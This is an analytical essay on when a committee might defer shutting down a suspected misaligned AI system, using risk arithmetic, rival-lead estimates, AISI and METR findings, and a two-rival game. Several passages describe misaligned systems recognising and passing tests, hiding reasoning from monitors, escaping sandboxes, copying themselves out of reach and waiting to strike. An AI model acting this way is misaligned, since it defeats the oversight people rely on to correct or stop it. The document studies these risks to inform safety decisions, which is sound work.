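Developers rarely decide just once whether to shut a system down. A committee may agree to keep it running for a month, find at its next meeting that nothing has gone wrong, and agree to another month. If each month carries a 2% chance of catastrophe, the chance of getting through twelve months without one is 0.98¹², or 78.5%, so the risk over the year is 21.5%.

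The monthly meetings make this easy to miss. At each one, the members may compare a 2% risk with a ten-point reduction in rival risk and readily choose to continue. But the committee gets that reduction only once, for running the system for the whole period. By the simple threshold of 12.5%, at most six months of deferral would have been acceptable. A committee that had considered the whole year might have refused the first month, or accepted it only with a date for stopping.

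However, the risks of the first six months have passed, so they are no reason to stop in the seventh. The members should compare the total risk still ahead with the protection still to come. In practice both will have changed, because a more capable system can do more damage and the rival may have caught up.

The 21.5% also assumes that each month's risk is independent of the others. That would be right for accidents with unrelated causes, but whether the system is misaligned stays the same for all twelve months. If there is a 34.5% chance that it is misaligned, and a misaligned system has a 5.8% chance of causing a catastrophe each month, the first month's risk is again 2%, but the year's risk is about 17.6%.

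On the same assumptions, a year without trouble would reduce the suspicion from 34.5% to about 20%. This would give the committee some reason to feel reassured if a misaligned system were equally likely to act in any month. But a quiet year is poor evidence against a system that is waiting until it is strong enough to succeed, because that system would also cause no trouble in the meantime. It would act when it could do the most harm.

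### Waiting for better evidence

A good reason to defer shutdown briefly is that the developer may soon know more. The value of that knowledge can be worked out from the same example.

Suppose the developer could find out immediately and with certainty whether the system was misaligned. It would leave an aligned system on, with a risk of 20%, and switch a misaligned one off, with a risk of 30%. The average risk over the two cases would be 23.4%, about 6.6 points lower than the risk of shutting down without knowing, so even a perfect investigation would be worth at most 6.6 points of added risk.

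Real investigations are imperfect. Suppose that a month of testing flags 80% of misaligned systems and 10% of aligned ones, and that the developer shuts down any system the tests flag. The total risk is then 25.6%. If the system runs during the month, the chance that it causes a catastrophe before the tests finish adds roughly two percentage points, bringing the total to 27.6%. This is lower than the risk of shutting down permanently (30%) or carrying on regardless (30.7%).

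The figures support investigating, but the developer could also do this by switching the system off and testing isolated copies. If a month without the system raised rival risk by only one point, the total risk would be 26.6%, a point lower than if the system kept running during testing. Keeping it running makes sense if losing that month would raise rival risk considerably, or if researchers can get the evidence only by watching the system do real work. Some faults may appear only in unusual situations that nobody thinks to test.

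Waiting for test results has no value if no result would change the decision. A committee that would keep the system running regardless of the results has already decided to continue. Before agreeing to wait, the committee could write down which results would lead it to shut the system down and when it expects to have them.

Waiting also loses its value if the system can hide the evidence. Suppose misaligned systems recognise the tests and behave well, so that the tests flag only 10% of them, the same proportion as aligned systems, and therefore provide no information. The total risk is then 30.6% before counting the risk from the month of testing, so the developer would have done better to shut the system down at once.

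Waiting also doesn't help much if the system becomes harder to stop. In a month, staff may move more of their work onto it, other programs may come to depend on it, and a misaligned system may copy itself somewhere out of reach. If the tests still catch 80% of misaligned systems but shutdown attempts work only half the time, the total risk is about 30.4%, including two percentage points for the month itself, and waiting no longer has an advantage.

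Both problems may grow with time. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, interviewed 25 experts about how developers check their systems now and how those checks could fail. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* explains that oversight includes auditing a model before deployment, monitoring it during use and investigating incidents afterwards. A developer that waits for evidence relies on auditing and monitoring to produce it, and on investigations to interpret whatever goes wrong.

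### Deciding without trustworthy probabilities

This comparison requires numbers that developers may not have. Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, describes the science of losing control of AI as nascent. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system would try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has only taught the model to do well on them. She also thinks it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead, because AI systems that improve AI research might suddenly produce much more dangerous ones.

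Some experts give probabilities for how AI will turn out. According to 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, Karnofsky said in July 2025 that the odds of things going well were about 50-50 even if humanity remained reckless. Such a judgement can be thoughtful, but there is no record of past cases to check it against. It also concerns the whole future of AI, whereas a committee needs a figure for one system over one period.

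The committee can still work out how high the probability of misalignment would have to be for shutting down to be better. In the corrected example, that threshold is about 32%. Members who can't choose between 15% and 25% don't need to, since continuing is better at either figure, but they should settle whether the probability could be 40%.

Suppose half the members put the probability of misalignment at 5% and the other half put it at 60%. If the decision has to be made immediately, only the average matters, because total risk in this model rises in a straight line with that probability. The average here is 32.5%, almost exactly at the break-even point. But such wide disagreement also means that a good test would be unusually valuable, which can't be seen from the average alone.

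Decision theorists have also proposed rules that don't require a probability of misalignment. Under one of them, minimax regret, the developer chooses the option whose worst possible mistake is smallest. Shutting down an aligned system adds 10 points of risk, while running a misaligned one adds 21. The rule therefore favors a shutdown, however strong or weak the evidence of misalignment is.

However, the rule still needs estimates of the damage, and these can be manipulated. Suppose someone persuades the committee that the risk from rivals would be 80% after a shutdown and 30% with an aligned system running. Shutting down an aligned system would then raise the risk of catastrophe by 50 percentage points, while running a misaligned one would raise it by only 6, because a catastrophe would be likely even after a shutdown. The same cautious rule would now recommend continuing. A committee that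 reasons from the worst case has to do so for both the AI system and the rivals, or its decision will depend on which danger was described more frighteningly.

I think the numbers still have some use, because a committee that writes them down will at least notice if it has counted the whole risk from rivals, rather than only the part that keeping the system running would remove, or if it has assumed that a system working against it would protect it from those rivals.

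### How well anyone can estimate system risk now

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), which assesses the danger from the company's own models, divides misalignment into kinds the company knows about and kinds it might have missed. The unknown kinds may be *pervasive*, affecting the model's behaviour generally, or *context-dependent*, appearing only in certain situations. The report considers how likely each kind is and whether the company would stop the harm. The first two estimates in the worked example address roughly the same questions.

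Anthropic gives its estimates mostly in words. It considers unknown severe pervasive misalignment "very unlikely" and thinks it "somewhat likely" that catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment would be mitigated. These phrases are hard to compare because one reader could take "very unlikely" to mean 1% and another 8%, and a difference of a few percentage points can change the decision in the example above.

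Much of the case depends on the claim that the models probably lack strong covert capabilities, or the ability to get around the company's oversight unnoticed. If they can't hide misbehaviour, failing to find any is good evidence that there is little to find. Anthropic itself acknowledges that its models might be better at concealment or recognise tests more often than it believes, and that their abilities or tendencies might change suddenly as models get larger. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment, but a review by Anthropic's own model would be worth very little if that model were the suspect system.

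METR reviewed the misalignment section that October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

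In terms of the worked example, Jurkovic and colleagues relied on a low chance that a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe, and much less on a low chance that the model was misaligned. This matters for deferral because capabilities change quickly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded from METR's later tests of public models, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities most useful for AI research were also getting harder to measure. A developer that keeps a suspect system because it is too weak to do much harm will need to check its capabilities again with every upgrade, and those checks are becoming less reliable.

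The October review was fairly light, and the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it redacted nothing. Examples missing from the public version led the reviewers to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Anthropic's stated level of risk has also changed. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) rated the risk from misaligned actions by the models then deployed as "very low, but not fully negligible". By the following summer, an Anthropic report rated the risk as "low". The two reports cover different models and use different methods, so the change cannot be quantified.

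METR has also assessed the risk that AI will speed up AI research too much. METR (2026) judged in May that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that this risk was very low, partly because the argument was not rigorous enough. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold.

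Competition makes such estimates harder for outsiders to check. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, explaining that it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible readings, which makes it more important for others to see it. A developer that defers a shutdown because of a rival may therefore cite the same rival as its reason for withholding evidence, and have to ask the public to trust its figures.

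Cotra argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that outside scientists can form their own views and judge the evaluators. She accepts that companies will need some redactions. In a shutdown decision, a committee that includes government members could see the redacted evidence, though its members would need enough expertise to question the company's interpretation.

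Monitoring is the other main source of evidence about a running system. Developers commonly have one AI model check another's actions, and often its written reasoning, to catch misbehaviour before it causes harm. In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that several of the properties that make this possible were weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some were weakening faster than AISI had expected.

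AISI tested how well models could solve mathematics problems without writing down their reasoning. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news summary of the findings, the best recent model solved problems that would take a strong student well over half an hour, while earlier models had managed only those that would take a few minutes. When a model works this way, a monitor that relies on written reasoning has none to read. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers told them to, although they struggled to keep this up over very long texts. AISI had no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use.

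In another experiment, researchers told models to break out of simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but could not see their reasoning. One recent model, tested in a pre-release version with its safeguards off, refused in most runs. When it did try, it escaped the weakest sandbox without raising an alarm about three times as often as earlier models. The monitor still caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. The experiment tested the models' ability to escape when told to, so it doesn't show how often they would try on their own.

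In nearly every run of a pre-release evaluation, the same model considered whether it was being tested. A pass should therefore reassure a developer less, much as in the example where 90% of misaligned systems could pass. The model may have had other reasons to behave well, but it is harder to rule out that it did so only because it suspected a test.

As 凤凰网科技 reports, AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to hide or needs long reasoning, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. A developer's monitors may well catch a long and complicated plot by a suspect system, but they are less likely to notice a short one. If the developer waits for a more capable model to help investigate, the suspect system may become harder to monitor in the meantime.

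## How real the external threat has to be

The risk from a rival is as hard to estimate as the risk from the suspect system. The argument for deferral assumes that a shutdown would give an outside party a dangerous advantage, that the result would be very bad, and that keeping the system running makes that result materially less likely. How well these assumptions hold depends first on whether the threat is a commercial competitor, a hostile state or an attack already under way.

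A competitor in the same country will probably gain from a shutdown. According to Amodei, American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company that switches off its best system can expect another to overtake it soon. It is harder to show that this would be very bad, because the competitor obeys the same laws and may be just as careful. The developer may believe it is more responsible than the competitor, but it has just found evidence that its own system is misaligned.

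When the rival is a hostile state, it is easier to argue that its gaining an advantage would cause harm, but harder to argue that a shutdown would give it one. The state has to catch up with a whole country's AI industry, and the other companies keep working when one of them shuts a system down. If the second-best American company is three months behind the first and China is eight months behind, a shutdown at the first company leaves the United States five months ahead. This reasoning fails if one developer is far ahead of its domestic competitors, or if they all find the same flaw and stop together.

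The strongest ground for deferring shutdown is an attack already under way, because the case doesn't depend on a forecast about a race with rivals. If a suspect system is blocking intruders from a hospital network, switching it off does harm within hours. This justification lasts only until the attack ends or staff can defend the network another way. It also covers only the copies defending the network, so it doesn't justify letting other copies write the code for the next model.

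### How long the lead is

People usually have in mind America's lead over China. Epoch AI, a research group, ranks models on an index that combines many benchmarks. From 2023 to the end of 2025, the top model on that index was always American, and Chinese models trailed by four to fourteen months, with an average of seven.

CAISI (2026), a US government testing centre, got a similar result in the spring of 2026, when it placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the best American models. DeepSeek's own figures implied a gap of two months. Much of the difference came from the choice of tests. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of hard science questions, DeepSeek's model scored 90% and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 91%. On an unpublished programming test, they scored 44% and 60%. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance, so it could not pick the ones that favoured American models.

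Other reports give the gap as a percentage, which makes it sound much smaller. Stanford University's AI Index put the leading American model 2.7% ahead in March 2026 and called the gap "effectively closed", according to Business Today (2026). *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence analysts measured 6% in June, down from 9% in May. The Chinese state newspaper China Daily gave a figure of about 3% in October in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). None of these percentages converts directly into months. Two models can both do well on an easy test even if only one can do the harder work that matters in a conflict.

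Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, shows that a rival model can lead at one task and trail far behind at another. It beat the leading American models at front-end coding, the programming of what users see on a screen, and Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported that it had "all but erased" the American lead. A week after the release, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) published a joint test of Kimi K3's hacking ability. The testers gave models 41 known flaws in the engine that runs programs inside the Chrome browser. The strongest models turned an average of 20 into attacks that could run any code on the target, and Kimi K3 turned none. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. A committee that fears cyberattacks should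 use these results rather than a coding leaderboard.

In Stanford FSI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic estimates the lead at six to nine months and thinks it would be nearer eighteen without *distillation*, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies and wants tighter controls on their access to chips, so it is not neutral, but its estimate is close to CAISI's.

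By November 2026 the gap seemed more likely to widen. The US government had restricted Chinese companies' use of overseas data centres, and OpenAI and Anthropic had tightened their defences against distillation. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reported delays to flagship models such as Z.AI's GLM-5.5. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that Moonshot expected its usual six months between major releases to become twelve or more if it lost all its overseas computing.

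A single Chinese release can change all these figures. DeepSeek's R1 did so in January 2025, when by Anthropic's (2025) estimate it temporarily cut the lead from eighteen months to six. The figures also depend on the method of counting. The analyst scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, points out that companies release models at intervals, so a new Chinese model's ability usually falls between those of two American ones. If a Chinese model released in June falls between American models from January and April, the gap is five months measured from the January model and two measured from the April model. Most estimates also cover only public models, but a suspect system may be unreleased and well ahead of anything on sale, and rivals may have unreleased models as well.

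A committee meeting at the end of 2026 could reasonably assume a lead over China of four to nine months in general ability, and longer in hacking. It should assume a shorter lead over everyone else who might misuse AI, because Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, had trailed the best closed ones by only four months on average since January 2026.

### Chips, factories and the speed of catching up

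America's lead in computing power is larger than its lead in models. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a 2025 essay, put American computing power at ten times China's and judged this to be worth a lead of one or two years. A developer that shuts down a suspect system loses a good model but keeps the larger advantage, its chips, which it can use to run an older model or train a replacement.

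The same essay calculates that safety rules adding 1–2% to training costs would reduce a tenfold advantage only to about 9.8. This is a good answer to the claim that testing requirements will lose the race, but it doesn't apply to a shutdown, which could deprive a developer of much more than 2% of its research. The essay's figures on chip exports are more useful. It cites a projection that the United States would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips, and ten times as much if smuggling continued. Legal sales of advanced chips could cut the advantage to about two. A government therefore has other ways to protect its lead, some perhaps more powerful than keeping one suspect system running.

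China may already be ahead in deploying AI. Caixin Global (2026), summarising the Stanford index, reported that the United States led in notable models and private investment, and China in publications and robots. If wars and economies depend more on factories and drones than on the best model, shutting down an American lab's model would change little, because that model was never holding China back.

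A lead also takes time to lose. Suppose that a rival is eight months behind and makes one month's worth of progress every month. If the developer stopped all research, the rival would catch up in eight months. If the developer went back to an older system and worked at half the rival's speed, the rival would need sixteen. If the developer had matched the rival's speed before the suspect system doubled it, going back to that speed would preserve the lead, although the lead would stop growing.

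The rival might also be speeding up. If its own AI let it work twice as fast while the developer worked at the normal pace, the rival would close the same gap in eight months. A committee therefore needs to know how fast each side would move after the shutdown, which matters as much as the gap between them.

Amodei's position leaves more room for a shutdown than people who cite it may realise. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) reports his argument that democracies can slow their AI development by no more than the length of their lead. If the lead is six months, this argument gives no reason to refuse a three-month shutdown at one company.

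### Whether the rival would use the time

A shutdown helps a rival only if the rival can use the delay, and Chinese companies may not be trying to reach the most powerful AI as quickly as possible. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, examines China's attitude to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at human level on a wide variety of tasks. It concludes that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not guide the Chinese AI community as it does Silicon Valley, and might never do so. Astral Codex Ten describes a "fast follow" strategy, in which China accepts a lag of a year or two in models and tries to win by putting AI to use.

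Beijing could change its mind, and a long American delay might give it a reason to. But Chinese developers also benefit from copying American models through distillation, which saves them nine to twelve months by Chhabra's figures. Shutting down a public model may therefore slow the companies that were copying it, unless they can copy another company's model instead. Shutting down a system that only the developer's own staff can use wouldn't have this effect.

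A rival may face the same safety problems. If its system fails visibly, it will have to stop and fix it, which gives the first developer time. If the misalignment stays hidden, nothing slows the rival down, and it may hand more and more work to a system it doesn't control.

Amodei expects Chinese projects to be more dangerous than American ones. In a passage quoted by Bauschard, he writes that they would run "the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing". The published evidence for this is thin, and much of it concerns misuse by people. UK AISI / CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks, but the testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so the test didn't compare Kimi K3's safeguards with theirs. The test also didn't examine whether any model had aims of its own. Moonshot also planned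 to publish Kimi K3's weights, which would make it impossible to shut the model down.

A developer with a suspect system is poorly placed to use Amodei's argument in any case. It may still be more careful than its rival, since it looked for the problem and found it, but it loses that advantage if it carries on as before.

### From a better model to domination

The case that authoritarian states must not develop advanced AI first depends on what they could do with it and how hard that would be to undo. Anthropic argues that the countries that lead in AI can shape the rules and norms that govern it, and warns that governments will soon be able to use AI to repress their citizens on an unprecedented scale. Clark (2025), an Anthropic co-founder, told Congress that AI built in authoritarian countries will carry authoritarianism with it, whatever its builders prefer. Amodei adds that China could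 dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

This case is strongest if AI can speed up AI research. A developer whose systems do most of its research might then turn a lead of a few months into one of several years. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes how a state could use such a lead to interfere with its rivals' AI, then build an economic and industrial advantage, and finally a military one. The state would then have a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning that no competitor could seriously resist it. A government with automated police and surveillance would also have less to fear from a revolt, so its rule might last longer than any earlier tyranny. Even a small chance of that would justify accepting some system risk.

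Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but considers the rest of Amodei's argument "more asserted than demonstrated". A country can lead in benchmarks, hacking, robotics, manufacturing or energy without leading in all of them. Drones, for example, require minerals, factories, trained engineers and supply lines, which a better model doesn't supply. Bauschard asks which capability the leader would have, whether it would work outside a benchmark, whether the other side could counter it, and whether the advantage would survive the next model release. CNAS likewise concludes that AGI "would not automatically convert to geopolitical dominance", because a state would have to turn it into wealth and power at an acceptable cost, and might fail. *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, a reply to the company in the ChinAI newsletter, compares Anthropic's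 certainty about that competition to religious dogma.

Nuclear weapons are a further obstacle, because a state trying to dominate a nuclear rival would have to disable nearly all of the rival's weapons before the rival could fire them. Delaney doubts that even an early superintelligence, a system better than people in every strategically important field, could do this. A country can disconnect its nuclear command systems from outside networks so that hackers can't reach them. More speculative methods, such as swarms of tiny drones that block missile launches, would probably leave dozens of warheads working.

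Nuclear deterrence protects countries that have nuclear weapons or a reliable ally with them. It is less useful against theft, economic pressure or manipulation, since few governments would start a nuclear war over a stolen model. It also doesn't remove the fear of domination. Delaney estimates about a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. This is one researcher's judgement of what the Chinese government would believe, and that belief could be wrong.

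Bauschard's most important objection for a shutdown decision is that Amodei warns that AI may escape its makers' control, yet assumes in the passage on China that it will remain obedient to the state. That assumption may be right for some systems, but a committee with evidence against its own system has particular reason to doubt it.

Neither side has proved its case, but a committee can ask what a particular rival could do after a particular shutdown without settling the whole debate. Fear of lasting domination supports deferral most strongly when AI is already speeding up research, the rival is close behind, and the developer has good reason to think the rival can control what it builds. That fear supports deferral much less when the rival is eight months behind and relies on copying.

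### Defence and research

The third premise depends on what work the suspect system does. A system that blocks intruders or repairs vulnerable software protects people directly, but one that designs experiments for the next model protects nobody until the developer has trained that model, tested it and found a protective use for it.

Chhabra argues that six to nine months of superior cyber capability matters a great deal for national security. A defender with a better model can find and repair flaws before an attacker's model can exploit them. This is a reason to have a capable model, but not necessarily the suspect one. If the developer's previous model is three months older and the rival is eight months behind, the previous model is still five months ahead of the rival's best. An attacker needs only one way in, so even a small loss of capability may hurt defenders, but much less than losing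 AI defences altogether. The previous model must also be trustworthy, which the developer can't assume if it trained both models with the same methods.

The size of the attack matters too. Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, with no active defenders in the simulation. UK AISI and CAISI concluded from this that it could attack small, weakly defended business systems on its own if someone gave it the task and a way in. Such an attack could seriously damage a hospital, and a government should take it seriously, but it would not be a catastrophe on the scale of losing control of a frontier system.

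War makes it harder to keep these distinctions. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, describe how conflicts could push governments and armed groups to deploy less aligned systems. Time is short in a conflict, and safety measures slow things down. AI may also replace officials who are no longer available, which would give a misaligned system more information and power. Early deployment can make later problems harder to notice and reverse. Kempkey and colleagues call this the most speculative part of their analysis, and note that armies may prefer predictable systems. If they are right about the pressure, an attack under way is the strongest reason to defer a shutdown, but it is also when people are most likely to misjudge whether deferral is justified.

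### How continuing can help the rival

Deferral can also strengthen the rival it is supposed to hold back, most directly by making the model easier to steal. A model in heavy use needs copies of its weights on many computers, with many staff and programs connected to them. After a shutdown, the developer can keep a single copy offline. If the rival steals the weights, the developer may quickly lose its lead over that rival, and if the system is misaligned, two organisations will be running it. Delaney notes that a country with fewer chips might be unable to compete even with the same model, so theft would not always make the two sides equal.

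The worked example in the last section can include the risk of theft. In that example, an aligned system lowered rival risk from 30% to 20%. Suppose that running the system also creates a 20% chance that the rival steals the weights during the year, and that a theft returns rival risk to 30%. Average rival risk with an aligned system running is then 22%, so the system lowers the risk by eight percentage points instead of ten. The highest probability of misalignment at which continuing makes sense falls from about 32% to 28%. If a theft instead raised rival risk to 40%, the reduction would be only six points and the limit would be about 22%.

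Distillation works more slowly and requires no break-in, only access to the system's answers, so it matters for systems that the public can use. A developer could stop it by withdrawing the public version and keeping the system for internal work, but the developer would then still be running the suspect system where it can do the most harm.

A large lead may also frighten the rival into acting. FP Analytics warned in a 2025 report, cited by Bauschard, that if Beijing believed American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI before the advantage became permanent. Delaney analyses a related proposal by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who expect great powers to sabotage any rival's attempt to build superintelligence alone. The methods range from cyberattacks on data centres to missile strikes. Delaney estimates a 70% chance that China would expect to lose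 nearly all its power if it did not act, a 60% chance that it would then delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and a 60% chance that the United States would then back down. The chance of the whole sequence is therefore about 25%.

China has good reasons not to attack. An attack would risk war with a nuclear power, and China may expect to catch up anyway by copying. Nobody can say precisely when American progress would threaten China enough to provoke an attack. The 25% is a rough personal estimate, but a committee that counts the chance of a rival's victory after a shutdown should also count the chance of an attack if the system keeps running. A shutdown that the rival could verify might reassure it.

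### How people judge the threat in exercises

No government has yet faced this decision in public, so the closest evidence comes from games in which people play officials, companies and sometimes AI systems. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports the results of six sessions that RAND ran of a scenario called Two Moonshots. Participants had to advise the president. They first learned that China had begun a $200 billion programme to build AGI within twelve months, and then that a leading American company claimed to have reached AGI and wanted government support.

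The participants' recommendations matched how they ranked the dangers. Those who considered threats to humanity less serious than falling behind China wanted to hinder Chinese AI or speed up American AI. Those who stressed safety were willing to give up some advantage in return for an understanding with China. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured more aggressive action, fast enough to bypass the government's usual procedures.

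The scenario didn't include a suspect AI system to shut down, and six discussions can't show whether participants based their recommendations on their beliefs about China or chose beliefs that fit what they already wanted to do. Still, participants with the same briefing reached opposite conclusions because they disagreed about first-mover advantage, and the evidence on that is weak. They recognised this problem and wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether such an advantage would last.

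*Intelligence Rising* is an older and more elaborate game in which players run countries and technology companies that compete to build transformative AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) summarises 43 games played from 2020 to 2024, nearly 200 hours in total. An independent specialist interviewed the three senior facilitators about what they had seen. Theft of model weights or algorithmic secrets was among the most common events. Companies often stressed safety to governments but neglected it internally. Several teams often reached the most powerful AI at about the same time. When one side was clearly losing, it often used military force to stop the other from deploying its system.

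These patterns count against the idea that staying ahead brings safety, because leads in the game were often short and provoked attacks. The facilitators also became more willing to accept China "winning", especially if an agreement guaranteed Western countries' autonomy. But the findings are the recollections of three people who ran the game, and its rules partly determine how easy it is to steal a model or catch up. The game is also partly meant to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI, so its designers did not set out to test whether those risks are real.

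The AI Futures Project, which wrote "AI 2027", also runs tabletop exercises. The accounts of them are anecdotal. One player has described a game in which a worried and competent American government led an international pause and the humans won easily, and another in which the worried and competent government was China's and the AI systems won easily. In the second game, China had little to offer an American side that would not slow down, and could not win over even a trading partner such as Brazil. American companies' safety tests missed the misalignment because they looked for flagrant misbehaviour, which the AI avoided. The AI systems also used conflicts between people to advance their own aims.

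The organisers decided in advance what each government was like, and one organiser thought that China could have played more boldly. Two games are therefore weak evidence of how likely either outcome is. But they include a possibility that arguments for deferral often leave out, which is that the feared rival is the one trying to slow down.

RAND's Robot Insurgency scenario comes closest to depicting an attack under way. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour sessions, beginning in spring 2025, in which participants played senior members of the US National Security Council. In the first half, a huge cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, officials learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and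 were spreading worldwide. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials, 11 of whom took part in the last session, and the rest were analysts.

The best response depended on the attacker. If it was China, participants considered the attack an act of war and wanted to prepare for further moves, for example around Taiwan. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted to cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks. They regarded these responses as mutually exclusive, since the United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help. Blaming the wrong party would therefore make it harder for a government to deal with the actual attacker.

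In all four sessions, participants also doubted that the government could carry out a wide shutdown. The systems were vehicles, robots and infrastructure across the country, owned by many companies, some of them foreign. A developer whose suspect system is still in its own data centres could shut it down much more easily, but may lose that advantage if it waits until copies have spread.

A developer that is unsure who is attacking it may keep its suspect system running as a defence when that system is itself the source of the attack or is helping the intruder. Participants looked for measures worth taking whoever was responsible. Those they found included strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that an attacker might have compromised.

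## What happens when rivals reason the same way

A developer that weighs the risk from its suspect system against the risk from a rival treats the rival's behaviour as fixed. But the rival may also be running a suspect system, and its committee may be deferring a shutdown because it fears the developer. Each side's decision to keep its system running then adds to the danger that the other cites for doing the same. Both committees can reason carefully and still end up with a risk that neither would have chosen.

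### A game with two suspect systems

Suppose two rivals each run a suspect system, and each must decide whether to stop or continue without knowing what the other will do. Each system left running has an independent probability *d* of destroying everything, which would leave both sides with nothing. If there is no catastrophe, they divide a prize worth 1, which stands for whatever wealth, security and influence the technology brings. They get half each if they make the same choice. If only one side continues, it gets 0.8 and the other gets 0.2.

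Each side's expected payoff is its share of the prize multiplied by the chance that there is no catastrophe.

| Outcome | Expected payoff | If *d* = 0.2 | If *d* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stop | 0.5 each | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One continues: payoff to the side that continues | 0.8(1 − *d*) | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| One continues: payoff to the side that stops | 0.2(1 − *d*) | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Both continue | 0.5(1 − *d*)² each | 0.32 | 0.125 |

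If the rival stops, continuing is better when 0.8(1 − *d*) > 0.5, which means *d* is below 0.375. If the rival continues, continuing is better when 0.5(1 − *d*)² > 0.2(1 − *d*). Dividing both sides by (1 − *d*) leaves 0.5(1 − *d*) > 0.2, so *d* must be below 0.6.

When *d* is below 0.375, each side does better by continuing, whatever the other does, so continuing is the *dominant* choice. But if both sides continue, both do worse than if both had stopped, which makes this a *prisoner's dilemma*. At *d* = 0.2, each gets 0.32 instead of 0.5, and the chance of catastrophe is 36%. That chance rises with *d*, reaching about 60% at *d* = 0.37, where both sides still continue.

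When *d* is between 0.375 and 0.6, each side wants to do whatever the other does. Both stopping and both continuing are *equilibria*, meaning that neither side can gain by changing its choice alone. Game theorists call this kind of coordination game a *stag hunt*. Both sides prefer to stop together, but a side that doubts the other will stop may continue anyway. At *d* = 0.4, a side should continue if it thinks there is more than a 25% chance that its rival will continue. At *d* = 0.5, the threshold is 80%.

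When *d* is above 0.6, stopping is dominant, and each side should shut its system down even if it is certain that the other won't.

These limits depend on how bad a catastrophe is. In the example, its value is 0, no worse than the rival taking the whole prize. If a catastrophe is *k* times as bad as the whole prize is good, the two limits become 0.3/(0.8 + *k*) and 0.3/(0.5 + *k*). With *k* = 1, they fall to about 17% and 20%. At a system risk of 10%, close to the figure in the single-developer example, the game is a prisoner's dilemma if *k* is below 2.2, and stopping is dominant if *k* is above 2.5. Many people would say human extinction is far more than 2.5 times as bad as winning is good, so on these assumptions they should stop whatever the rival does.

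The result also depends on whether the two systems fail independently. Suppose they share a flaw, so that either both cause a catastrophe or neither does. If the rival continues, everyone faces the danger, and the other side doesn't add to it by continuing too. Continuing alongside the rival is then always better than stopping alone, so stopping is never dominant. Mutual stopping is still an equilibrium above 0.375 when *k* = 0, but both sides would have to trust each other to reach it.

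### When the two sides disagree about the danger

Two committees looking at different evidence will rarely reach the same estimate of *d*. Suppose that one side believes *d* is 0.2, the other believes it is 0.5, and each knows what the other believes. The optimistic side continues whatever the other does. The worried side would prefer that both stop, but since its rival is continuing, it gets 0.125 by continuing and 0.1 by stopping. It therefore continues too, which gains it 0.025 but, by its own estimate, raises the chance of catastrophe from 50% to 75%.

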